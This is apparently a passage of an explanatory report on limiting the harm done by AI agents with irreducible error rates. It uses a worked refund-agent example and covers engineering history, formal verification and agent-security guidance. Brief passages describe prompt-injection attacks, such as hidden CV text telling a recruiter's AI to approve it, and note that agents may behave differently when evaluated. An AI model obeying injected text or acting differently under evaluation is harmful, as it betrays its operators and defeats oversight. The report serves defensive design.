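# Risk containment for AI systems whose error rates cannot be reduced to zero

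## Errors, harms and what makes an error rate irreducible

Risk containment is the practice of limiting the damage a system's errors can do, rather than making the errors rarer. Engineers have long applied it to machines whose parts fail. For example, reactors sit inside thick-walled buildings, and banks limit what a cash machine will pay out in a day. It now matters for artificial intelligence because companies give work to agents, which are AI systems that don't just produce text but also take actions through software tools, such as paying an invoice or changing a database. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time is useful, but it is still wrong five times in every thousand. If it acts thousands of times a day, someone has to decide beforehand how much damage those errors can be allowed to do.

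People disagree about how to determine what makes an error rate irreducible, partly over facts and partly because "error", "risk" and especially "irreducible" each have several meanings.

### Error, hazard, harm and risk

An error is an output or action that departs from what was correct or intended. Harm is the damage that follows when an error reaches people, property or institutions. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds, and it pays 90 euros on an order of 30. The payment is an error even if a clerk spots it and cancels it in time to prevent harm. If the payment goes through, the harm is the 60 euros that the retailer never gets back.

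A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the agent's authority to move money, and it exists before anything goes wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as tracing the steps from hazard to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published estimates for AI only measure what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but it does not give the likelihood or amount of harm.

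Risk has two standard definitions. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows Guide 51 on matters of content because that guide deals with harm to people, and this seems the right choice here too. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund has suffered a loss, but under ISO 31000 a retailer whose objectives include only its own costs could count the refusal as a small gain.

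Computer engineers use some of these words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause of an error, such as a programmer's mistake. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the machine. A failure occurs when that wrong state affects the service the user receives, and many errors never cause a failure. "Failure" in this usage therefore corresponds to "error" in the sense given above.

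### Three senses of "irreducible"

An error rate is the number of errors per stated unit, such as a refund or a month of use. The irreducible part is what remains after every available improvement. People give three different reasons for claiming that this part exists, and some of those reasons stay valid longer than others.

One source of irreducible error is chance noise in the task. Suppose the agent decides whether to pay customers who report lost parcels, and it sees only the order and the courier's tracking record. Among reports with identical records, 98 in 100 are honest and 2 are not. Any fixed rule has to treat them all alike. Paying them all is wrong 2% of the time and refusing them all is wrong 98% of the time, so the agent cannot get below 2%, however skilled it is. More generally, if "pay" is the right answer with probability *p* given everything the agent can see, the lowest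 attainable error rate on such cases is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This minimum can be proved, but only for a fixed set of inputs. A photograph of the parcel on the doorstep would help the agent distinguish some of the honest reports from the dishonest ones, and the minimum would fall.

Another ground for calling an error rate irreducible is a proven limit for a whole class of systems. John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, give an example. If every component of a machine errs with probability ε, so does the last component, which produces the output. The machine therefore cannot err less often than ε, however good the rest of the design. Von Neumann proposed to avoid this limit by carrying every message on a bundle of many lines, read as "yes" when nearly all the lines are on and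 as "no" when nearly all are off. No single component then determines the output, and if ε is small enough, adding lines brings the machine's error rate as close to zero as the designer likes. The limit holds only for machines with a single output line. Anyone who cites a proof of a minimum error rate for AI should therefore say which systems the proof covers, and whether they include an agent with its tools and checks.

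Most claims that an error rate is irreducible rest on the limits of present methods, which are a weaker basis than a theorem. American reactor builders in the 1950s had no theorem about accidents. Even so, Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report that the industry's keenest proponents accepted that the chance of a severe accident could not fall to zero, and were reluctant to go ahead without enough insurance. Private insurers offered up to 60 million dollars of cover per reactor, and in 1957 Congress added 500 million dollars of government cover. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, also generalise from experience when they conclude that faults in computer systems are unavoidable and that no system is therefore ever totally safe.

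AI errors are hard to eliminate partly because developers do not fully understand the systems they build. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit billions of free variables to data by optimisation and have no complete blueprint of the resulting logic, which makes it hard to find and remove the cause of a given error. An error rate that is irreducible only in present practice may drop with the next model, but a retailer that has to decide this month must still work with the current rate.

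### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about how many errors a system will make. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even when the error rate is known exactly. Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 refunds a month and has exactly a 0.5% chance of error on each. The expected number of errors is 500, but few months will have exactly 500. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 22, and roughly 19 months in 20 will have between 456 and 544 errors. Further study of the agent will not narrow that range, though the retailer can easily budget for it.

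Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better evidence could reduce it. For example, the retailer's agent has never sent a whole batch of payments with the wrong amounts, but it might, and the retailer does not know whether to expect this once a year or once a century. Tests and longer records would help the retailer estimate the rate. Touzet and colleagues consider most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to be of this kind, because the historical data are thin, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and the models are hard to interpret. Although this uncertainty is reducible in principle, they expect it to persist for as long as developers build AI in the present way.

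### Where the idea of containment came from

The idea of planning for errors is older than electronics. Avižienis and colleagues begin their history of it in 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, advised that separate and independent computers, who were then people, should make the same calculation, preferably by different methods. The first electronic machines, in the late 1940s and early 1950s, had such unreliable parts that their builders followed the same advice, running units in pairs and comparing their results, or in threes and taking a vote.

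Von Neumann supplied a theory of the vote. Run three copies of a machine, each wrong with probability η, and pass their answers to a component that outputs the majority and itself errs with probability ε. If the copies err independently, the probability of a wrong result is at most

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. Three copies that each err 1% of the time, with a voting component that errs 0.1% of the time, give a wrong result about 0.13% of the time, mostly because of the voting component. Von Neumann also found that with voting at stage after stage, the error rate settles a little above ε if ε is below one sixth. At or above that threshold, the output decays until it is no better than a coin toss. His rigorous construction roughly tripled the number of components for each layer of the machine, and he called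 it impractical, which is one reason he turned to bundles of lines. The gain from voting also depends heavily on the copies erring independently, since three copies with the same flaw will give the same wrong answer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several protections fail for one shared reason.

In 1967 Avižienis combined this kind of masking with practical methods of detection, diagnosis and recovery in what he called fault-tolerant systems. The field has since distinguished fault prevention, which keeps faults out of a system, from fault tolerance, which keeps the service correct while faults are present. A fault-tolerant system typically detects an error and then recovers from it, for instance by returning to a saved earlier state. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking alone is risky because it can hide the gradual loss of the spare parts it depends on. For example,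 a vote among three copies still gives the right answer after one has failed, so the failure goes unnoticed.

Whether fault tolerance counts as prevention or containment depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the refund agent, a wrong payment order is an error, which a check at the bank may then contain. If the system also includes the check, a wrong order that the check stops is an internal slip that never became an error. The narrower boundary is more useful for AI because it separates what the model does from what the surrounding measures do. Under that boundary, prevention means measures that make the agent's errors rarer, and containment means measures that limit the harm an error can do once the agent has made it. Each containment measure is a barrier, and the risk that remains after all measures is the residual risk.

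Nuclear engineers came to containment differently, because they could not learn about the worst accidents by letting them happen. "The trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic," recalled the physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the committee that reviewed early American reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints the passage in *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*. The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst plausible mishap and show that the design would prevent or mitigate it. For power reactors, the last line of defence became the containment building, a large and often domed structure around the reactor and its safety systems.

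The building was one of several layers of protection, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, explain the idea with a ship. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into making that one reliable. Wellock quotes a 1965 letter to Congress in which Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), described both safeguards against a serious accident and containment of the radioactive material if one occurred.

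According to NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, regulators wrote the 1962 siting rules partly on the assumption that the containment building would hold even in a serious accident. Reactors then grew, but Walker and Wellock note that vendors did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 a task force thought a meltdown improbable but concluded that a melting core could breach the building if the emergency cooling failed. Regulators could no longer be certain that this last barrier would hold, and they turned back to preventing the accidents that might breach it.

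### The refund agent in numbers

The choice between prevention and containment looks different for small frequent losses and for large rare ones, and the retailer has both. Its agent handles 100,000 refunds a month and errs on 0.5%, so 500 go wrong. At an average loss of 60 euros each, that costs 30,000 euros a month. The agent could also, at an unknown rate, send one faulty batch costing 2 million euros. If *q* is the probability of such a batch in a given month, the expected monthly loss in euros is

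30,000 + *q* × 2,000,000.

The two parts are equal when *q* is 1.5%, or about one batch every five and a half years. If batches are ten times rarer, they add only 3,000 euros a month to the expected loss, and everyday errors account for most of it. If batches come once a year on average, they cause far more of the loss than everyday errors do. The retailer does not know how often batches occur, so it does not know which part is larger.

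If the developer halves the everyday error rate to 0.25%, the everyday loss falls to 15,000 euros a month, but a faulty batch still costs 2 million euros. The better model may also send faulty batches less often, but a lower error rate on single refunds is not evidence that it does.

By contrast, a cap on hourly payments limits the loss from the faulty batch but does not stop everyday errors. If the average refund is also about 60 euros, the agent pays out 6 million euros in a 30-day month, or about 8,300 an hour. The retailer sets the cap at 20,000 euros an hour. Everyday errors cost about 42 euros an hour and pass under the cap. The faulty batch would now take 100 hours to pay out, and if staff notice it and stop the agent within two hours, the loss is at most 40,000 euros. If nobody stops the agent, the retailer still loses the full 2 million, only more slowly.

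| Measure | Everyday loss per month | Loss if a faulty batch goes out |
|---|---|---|
| None | €30,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Error rate halved | €15,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Cap of €20,000 an hour, agent stopped within two hours | about €30,000 | at most €40,000 |

There are three competing views on what to do with an AI system whose errors cannot be eliminated. Advocates of prevention would put most of the effort into making errors rarer, because an error that never happens harms nobody and needs no barrier. Advocates of containment believe some errors will always get through, and would put the effort into limiting the harm any one of them can do. Advocates of withholding believe nobody should use a system if no barrier can be relied on to contain its worst error, however rare that error seems to be.

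## The case for preventing errors

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product designer first makes the product itself safe, then adds guards against the remaining hazards, and only then warns the user about whatever is left. On a paper shredder, the slot is too narrow for a child's fingers, a switch cuts the power when someone lifts the lid, and a label warns about ties and necklaces. The order reflects how much can go wrong with each measure later. The slot stays narrow for the life of the machine, but the switch can jam, and the label helps only people who read it. The EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems, starting with a duty to remove or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible.

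### Removing the hazard

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, gave this reasoning its best-known form after an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. The plant held a large stock of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, because only a small part of it reacted on each pass through the reactors. Engineers could respond with stronger pipes and more alarms, but Kletz asked why a plant should hold so much of the liquid at all. In a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*, he urged designers to keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or use it under milder conditions. Engineers call this inherently safer design.

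Someone who removes a hazard does not need to know how often it would have caused harm. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a software example, in which the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, users who had not yet logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The maintainers then put about 20% of the program's code out of these users' reach. Users who have not logged in can no longer exploit any flaw in that code, including flaws that nobody has found.

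The retailer could similarly remove its refund agent's ability to send payments in batches if the agent doesn't need it. That would make a faulty batch impossible, but the agent could still send a long run of wrong single refunds. The retailer might therefore also let it pay only from an account that staff fill each morning with one day's refunds, about 200,000 euros. A malfunctioning agent could then lose 200,000 euros before someone refilled the account, instead of 2 million.

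Kletz would call the small account good design, but this report calls it containment. A more accurate model makes fewer errors but can still move just as much money. The engineers' order of measures therefore strongly supports removing hazards but only weakly supports spending the budget on a better model.

### What barriers cost

The argument for a better model depends more on what the alternative costs. Suppose clerks spend two minutes checking each of the retailer's refunds. That takes about 3,300 hours a month and, at 25 euros an hour, costs about 83,000 euros. The errors cost 30,000 euros, so the retailer would be worse off than with no check even if the clerks caught every error.

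A spending cap is cheaper, but it also blocks correct payments. If refunds triple after Christmas, the agent needs to pay out about 25,000 euros an hour, and a cap of 20,000 holds back a fifth of the money. The retailer can raise the cap to 30,000 for the season, but then a faulty batch that runs for two hours costs up to 60,000 euros instead of 40,000.

Barriers also need upkeep, and owners tend to neglect equipment they rarely use. The pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, had a refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber and a flare tower to deal with a leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. When about 40 tonnes escaped one night in 1984 and killed thousands of people, the refrigeration was off, the flare was out of service for repairs and the scrubber was on standby. The factory made the chemical only to turn it into pesticide, and Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but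 not essential.

The cap does not stop small errors, which cost the retailer 360,000 euros a year. It also does not help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. The retailer can make such errors rarer without a better model, for instance by having the agent pass doubtful cases to a clerk, but the agent then does less of the work.

### Firm requirements in five industries

The retailer can put a price on its losses. For harms too severe to price, advocates of prevention want guarantees, and they point out that other industries already demand them. Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries combine elements of two kinds of safety analysis, deterministic and probabilistic. In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose a limited number of severe accidents, assume pessimistic conditions, and show that the system still meets a fixed pass-or-fail criterion. In a probabilistic analysis,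 they trace as many accident sequences as they can and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is.

| Industry | Deterministic element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must prevent core damage after a coolant pipe breaks, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time | Yearly chance of core damage, chance of a release, harm to the public |
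| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of takeoff | Likelihood and severity ratings for many hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely leaving aside the chance of an attack | Expected yearly loss in money |
| Finance | Banks must show that they can withstand a severe recession or market fall | The loss that a portfolio should exceed on, say, only 5% of days |
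| Submarines (US Navy) | The hull must stay watertight and the boat must be able to recover from flooding | Selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

A fixed list of possible accidents can omit the one that happens. At Three Mile Island in 1979, equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with deterministic analysis, and nuclear engineers made more use of probabilities afterwards. By contrast, certifiers in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, accept only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, and they do not certify a boat based on a probability estimate.

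Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both elements too. They hold that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require deterministic proofs of safety against them. They also explain why nobody can supply such proofs for current models. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to list the accidents it must survive, and it may get around its developers' rules. Testers also cannot directly test a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI system. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into AI that developers can verify.

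The comparison is good evidence that dangerous industries don't rely on probabilities alone, but it is weaker evidence for prevention. Most of the requirements in the table apply after something has gone wrong, such as a pipe breaking, an engine failing or the market falling. In those cases, engineers guarantee that the system will survive the failure, which is containment. A cybersecurity severity score guarantees nothing. Even the nuclear requirement does not bring the probability of a meltdown to zero, because it covers only the accidents on the list.

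### What a formal proof covers

Some ordinary software has the kind of guarantee that Touzet and colleagues want. Formal verification means writing down a property that a program should have (the specification) and then proving, in a language that a computer can check, that the program has it. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a test shows that a bug exists, while a proof is a claim about all cases.

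File compression gives a short example. A presentation about the proof language Lean, by its developers, Lean (2026), contains a theorem about a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, which an AI had translated into Lean and proved correct. In ordinary notation, for every file *d*, every compression level *l* and every size limit *m*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*), *m*) = *d*, whenever the size of *d* is at most *m*.

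The theorem guarantees that any file within the limit comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. Testing cannot guarantee this, because a tester could try a million files and still miss one that comes back damaged.

The guarantee is narrower than "this program is correct". Two programs that passed the file along unchanged would satisfy the same equation without compressing anything. The equation also doesn't cover compressed files from other sources, such as one an attacker built to crash the decompressor. Other theorems could cover those cases, if someone thinks of them.

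Even within its scope, the theorem depends on assumptions. One is that Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written the core of the checker separately in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A riskier assumption is that the program behaves on a real machine as it does in the proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes fuzzed a verified zlib, feeding it many generated inputs, and found a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. The flaw was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, which was assumed to be correct in the proof.

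Engineers can shorten the list of assumptions by proving properties of the compiled program, the machine instructions that the processor executes. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof then no longer depends on a bug-free compiler. It still depends on accurate descriptions of the processor and operating system, which Keles considers a lot to trust.

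Anthropic and the company Theorem took this approach in October 2026, as described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). Such proofs had been too expensive for nearly everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) traces to OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing project. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software"), gives the details. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program checked the proofs. One of the bugs Claude found appears only when an image decoder receives about 64 megabytes of data and has more than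 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it. The proofs cover programs that run a single thread on one type of processor, in a modelled version of Linux.

### Guaranteed safe AI

These proofs concern software that Claude examined and establish nothing about Claude's own behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious scheme, in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will not.

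For the refund agent, the specification might be that no customer receives money for a parcel that arrived. The world model would then need to cover couriers who scan the wrong door and customers who lie. It should include every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution, but it need not be a complete model of the world. If it underestimates how often customers lie, the verifier can produce a valid limit that the agent still exceeds.

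Dalrymple later led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Theorem has ties to the same community. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* announced that two friends, Jason and Rajashree, had launched Theorem, and Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal later signed the report on the 123 libraries. But this work has gone furthest with conventional software, where programmers wrote every instruction and know what the program is for.

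Proofs about language models themselves cover much less. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry partners, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, but not that the reply is correct. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), generating the proof takes about 72 times as much work per processor as running the model normally. A retailer could use such a proof to confirm that its supplier had not swapped in a cheaper model.

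### When the specification is wrong or missing

When proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is writing the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved there, because a checked proof covers only the model and the specification that someone wrote down. An Anthropic experiment, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), supports their argument. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed. Claude found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules itself and reason informally about whether the code obeyed them, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of working out the rules, because being told which rule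 matters is also a strong hint about where to look.

Gaps in a specification can leave bugs undetected. SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly, had a bug even though engineers had formally verified parts of it. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, therefore sets out exactly which properties the engineers had proved. Keles would have people stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the property they proved.

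AI can write some of the missing specifications. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a programming benchmark, though the benchmark's own stricter check accepted only 81.3%. But those problems were self-contained, and Keles argues that correctness is harder to define the closer software comes to its users. A refund agent, for example, deals directly with customers, and no formula defines what makes a customer honest.

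### What partial proofs are still good for

Advocates of prevention can argue that proofs are worth having even when they cover only part of a system. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy the main implementation of Python into Lean, function by function, and prove properties of each copy. The work has covered only 16% of the implementation so far, but it has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Fixing those bugs reduces the number of failures that containment measures have to catch.

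The retailer could get a similar benefit from one modest rule in its payment software that caps total refunds on an order at the amount the customer paid. Engineers can state that rule exactly and prove that the software enforces it, whatever the agent requests. It would stop the refund of 90 euros on an order of 30. If such overpayments make up 40% of the everyday loss, the rule would cut that loss from 30,000 euros a month to 18,000. It would also block a batch in which every amount was ten times too high.

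In this report's terms, however, the rule is a barrier, because the agent errs as often as before and the proof makes the software around it more dependable. If a batch refunded thousands of orders in full when nobody had returned the goods, every payment would satisfy the rule, and the retailer would still need its hourly cap to limit the loss.

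## The case for containing harm, and how containment is designed

Advocates of containment worry most about errors like that batch, where every payment satisfies the rule but the total is ruinous. They argue that the size of a loss is easier to control than the frequency of the error that causes it. The retailer can quickly check how much money is in the account its agent pays from, even though it cannot find out how often the agent will send a faulty batch.

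### A weakness that may have no cure

Security engineers have made this argument about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. For example, a job applicant might put hidden text in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully fix this weakness.

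In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives text from the developer and from strangers as one stream and predicts what comes next.

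Developers can label the stranger's text or train the model to give it less weight. David C expects such techniques to make attacks harder, but he warns against any product sold as stopping them. A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with little authority can trick into using its greater authority on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

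He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use the agent's tools directly, work out the worst that could happen, and limit it with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more authority than that person. Under this rule, a refund agent reading a customer's email could look up that customer's orders and file a request, but it could not approve the refund. This would make the retailer much safer, but the agent could no longer do most of what the retailer bought it to do.

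David C offers this as a judgement about how present models work, not as a proven result. A different kind of model might one day keep instructions and data apart. But a retailer choosing a design this year must use the models available now, and a model that makes very few mistakes with honest customers may still follow a dishonest customer's instructions.

Some software vendors extend the argument to ordinary mistakes. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucination, a model's fluent but unsupported output, must be contained because nobody can eliminate it. The paper points out that a check that catches 95% of errors still misses one in twenty. On the retailer's 500 wrong refunds a month, that leaves 25, costing 1,500 euros. The paper therefore proposes further checks, some of which do not use a language model, such as comparing an amount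 with the one printed on the invoice. A second 95% check would leave about one error a month if it failed independently of the first, and all 25 if it missed the same ones. Răduță and colleagues work for a company that sells such systems and illustrate theirs with an invented insurer, so their paper explains the reasoning well but is little evidence that the checks work.

### Scope and reversibility

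Singapore's government has turned this reasoning into advice for companies. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, which IMDA revised again on 5 June, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

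IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) begins with bounding an agent's risks at the planning stage. It separates the likelihood of an error from its severity. An error is more likely if the agent chooses its own steps, if the task is complex, or if outsiders can send it material. Severity depends largely on the scope of the agent's actions and on whether anyone can reverse them. For example, an agent can damage a database only if it can write to it. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but nobody can take back an email to a customer.

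Dayos, an automation company, applied similar criteria to an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Staff scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before the agent carries it out. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security settings. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences but gives no figures for errors or losses, so the case shows that a company can sort its work this way but doesn't show how much harm this avoids.

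Refunds are hard to fit into this scheme. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company should consider human approval, but having clerks check every refund would cost the retailer more than the errors do. IMDA also recognises that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. The retailer therefore needs limits that software can enforce on every payment, and should have clerks review only the few payments where a mistake would be expensive.

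Security agencies in five countries are more cautious. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-authored Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which one of them, CISA (2026), announced on 1 May. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The retailer's agent pays out 6 million euros a month and reads customers' records, so it is hard to describe that way. At best, the retailer could argue that its barriers make the task low-risk.

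### Finding and cutting what the agent can reach

Suppose the retailer built its agent in a hurry. The agent pays from an account that holds 2 million euros, enough for ten days of refunds, so a faulty batch could empty it. The agent can also edit the order database and read the records of all 800,000 customers.

The design begins with a list of everything the agent can reach and the worst that could happen to each item if someone else controlled the agent. For the account, the worst case is losing the full 2 million. If the agent wrecked the order database, the retailer could not ship anything for the five days it would take to rebuild the records, and would lose 100,000 euros a day, or 500,000 in total. A leak could expose all 800,000 customers. The list takes engineers a few days to make and doesn't limit harm by itself, but they need it to decide where to put the barriers.

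Such a list easily omits what the agent can reach indirectly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made them. IMDA recommends tracing where untrusted data can travel through the whole system, which helps find such connections.

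Engineers then remove any access the agent does not need, which they call the principle of least privilege. The refund agent needs to read only one order at a time, so it loses access to the full customer file. It can record its decisions in a separate refund log, so it loses the right to edit orders. The retailer also removes the batch function and has the payment software send money only to the card or account that paid for the order. A wrong refund would then go to a known customer, whom the retailer can ask to return it.

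Removing access is the most dependable step because it works even if nobody notices the error. Advocates of prevention would also count it as prevention, since it removes the hazard. It is somewhat inconvenient, because staff must do the unusual jobs that the agent no longer can, or give it temporary access that expires when the job ends. It also does not prevent harm the agent can do with the access it needs, such as a refund agent's ability to pay refunds.

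The limits are of little use unless they are outside the model. IMDA prefers software that blocks a tool over an instruction not to use it, because the agent may ignore or misread the instruction. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, goes further with the agent that runs its payroll. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so it cannot leak them. It works with reference codes, and separate protected hardware does the calculations that need the real data.

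The next step is to keep test systems apart from live ones. Developers try out each new version of the agent on invented customers, with a payment system that moves no money. This contains errors that a change introduces. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* attributes roughly 70% of the company's service outages to changes. The retailer pays to maintain a realistic second copy of its systems.

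Even a realistic copy will lack some of the unexpected situations that arise in live work, and the agencies warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. The retailer can catch some of the problems that testing misses by giving a new version only 1% of live refunds at first, with its own account limited to 2,000 euros a day. A badly flawed version can then lose 2,000 euros on its first day instead of 200,000.

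### Limiting how much, how fast and how finally

For the access that remains, the retailer caps the size and rate of the agent's actions. The daily account and the hourly cap introduced earlier work together here. If a fault starts just after staff fill the account, and they stop the agent after *h* hours on the same day, the loss in euros is at most the smaller of

20,000 × *h* and 200,000.

The hourly cap is the tighter limit for the first ten hours, after which the account is empty. The retailer can cap other actions in the same way. The agent handles about 140 refunds an hour, or 420 in the busy weeks after Christmas, so the retailer can cap customer record lookups at 500 an hour without delaying anyone.

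A cap can be much tighter when people know the right total in advance. Before each monthly payroll run, Terminal 3's head of human resources caps the bank transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a small margin. Refund totals vary too much for that, so the retailer has to set its cap well above the average, and some errors will stay under it. Suppose an update makes the agent accept claims it should refuse, and the error rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. The retailer then loses 300,000 euros a month, but that is only about 417 euros an hour, which is too little to trigger the cap.

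Actions that nobody can undo need a delay. Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik, which sells software that reverses agents' changes, told a reporter for IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to reverse. A delay makes them reversible for a while. If the payment software holds each refund for four hours before releasing it, staff who stop the agent within four hours can cancel everything it did wrong. If they take longer, the loss on the first day is at most

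20,000 × (*h* − 4), up to the 200,000 in the account.

With the delay, customers wait four hours longer, but few will notice because card refunds often take days anyway. For large refunds, the retailer can also have a clerk check each one. If 1% of refunds are over 500 euros, clerks would check 1,000 a month. At two minutes each, the checks would cost about 830 euros a month.

Staging works for records as well as payments. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, helped a cleaning company deploy an agent that files job reports. Because the agent might overwrite a good record with a bad one, he had a second agent put new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo a mistake.

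A delay is useful only if someone reviews the waiting action. People who approve hundreds of requests get tired and come to trust the agent, so IMDA suggests measuring how often they overrule it and how quickly they decide. An approver who never rejects a request may not be reading them. IMDA also advises blocking the action if the approver cannot be reached, so that a refund, for example, is delayed rather than issued without review. A delay cannot protect customer data that has already left the company.

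Backups limit the damage an agent can do to records, provided it cannot change or delete the backups. If the retailer copies the order database every hour to a place the agent cannot access, it loses at most an hour of orders. The agencies want the same protection for logs, the records of what the agent did. The agent would have no write access to the logs, and a person would have to approve any request to delete them. Otherwise a malfunctioning agent could destroy the evidence that staff need to find the fault.

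Storing backups is cheap, but testing them takes staff time. Backups can't recover lost money, and they help little with errors that nobody notices for a long time. If the retailer keeps copies for 30 days and the agent has been corrupting a few records a day for two months, every copy contains some of the damage.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

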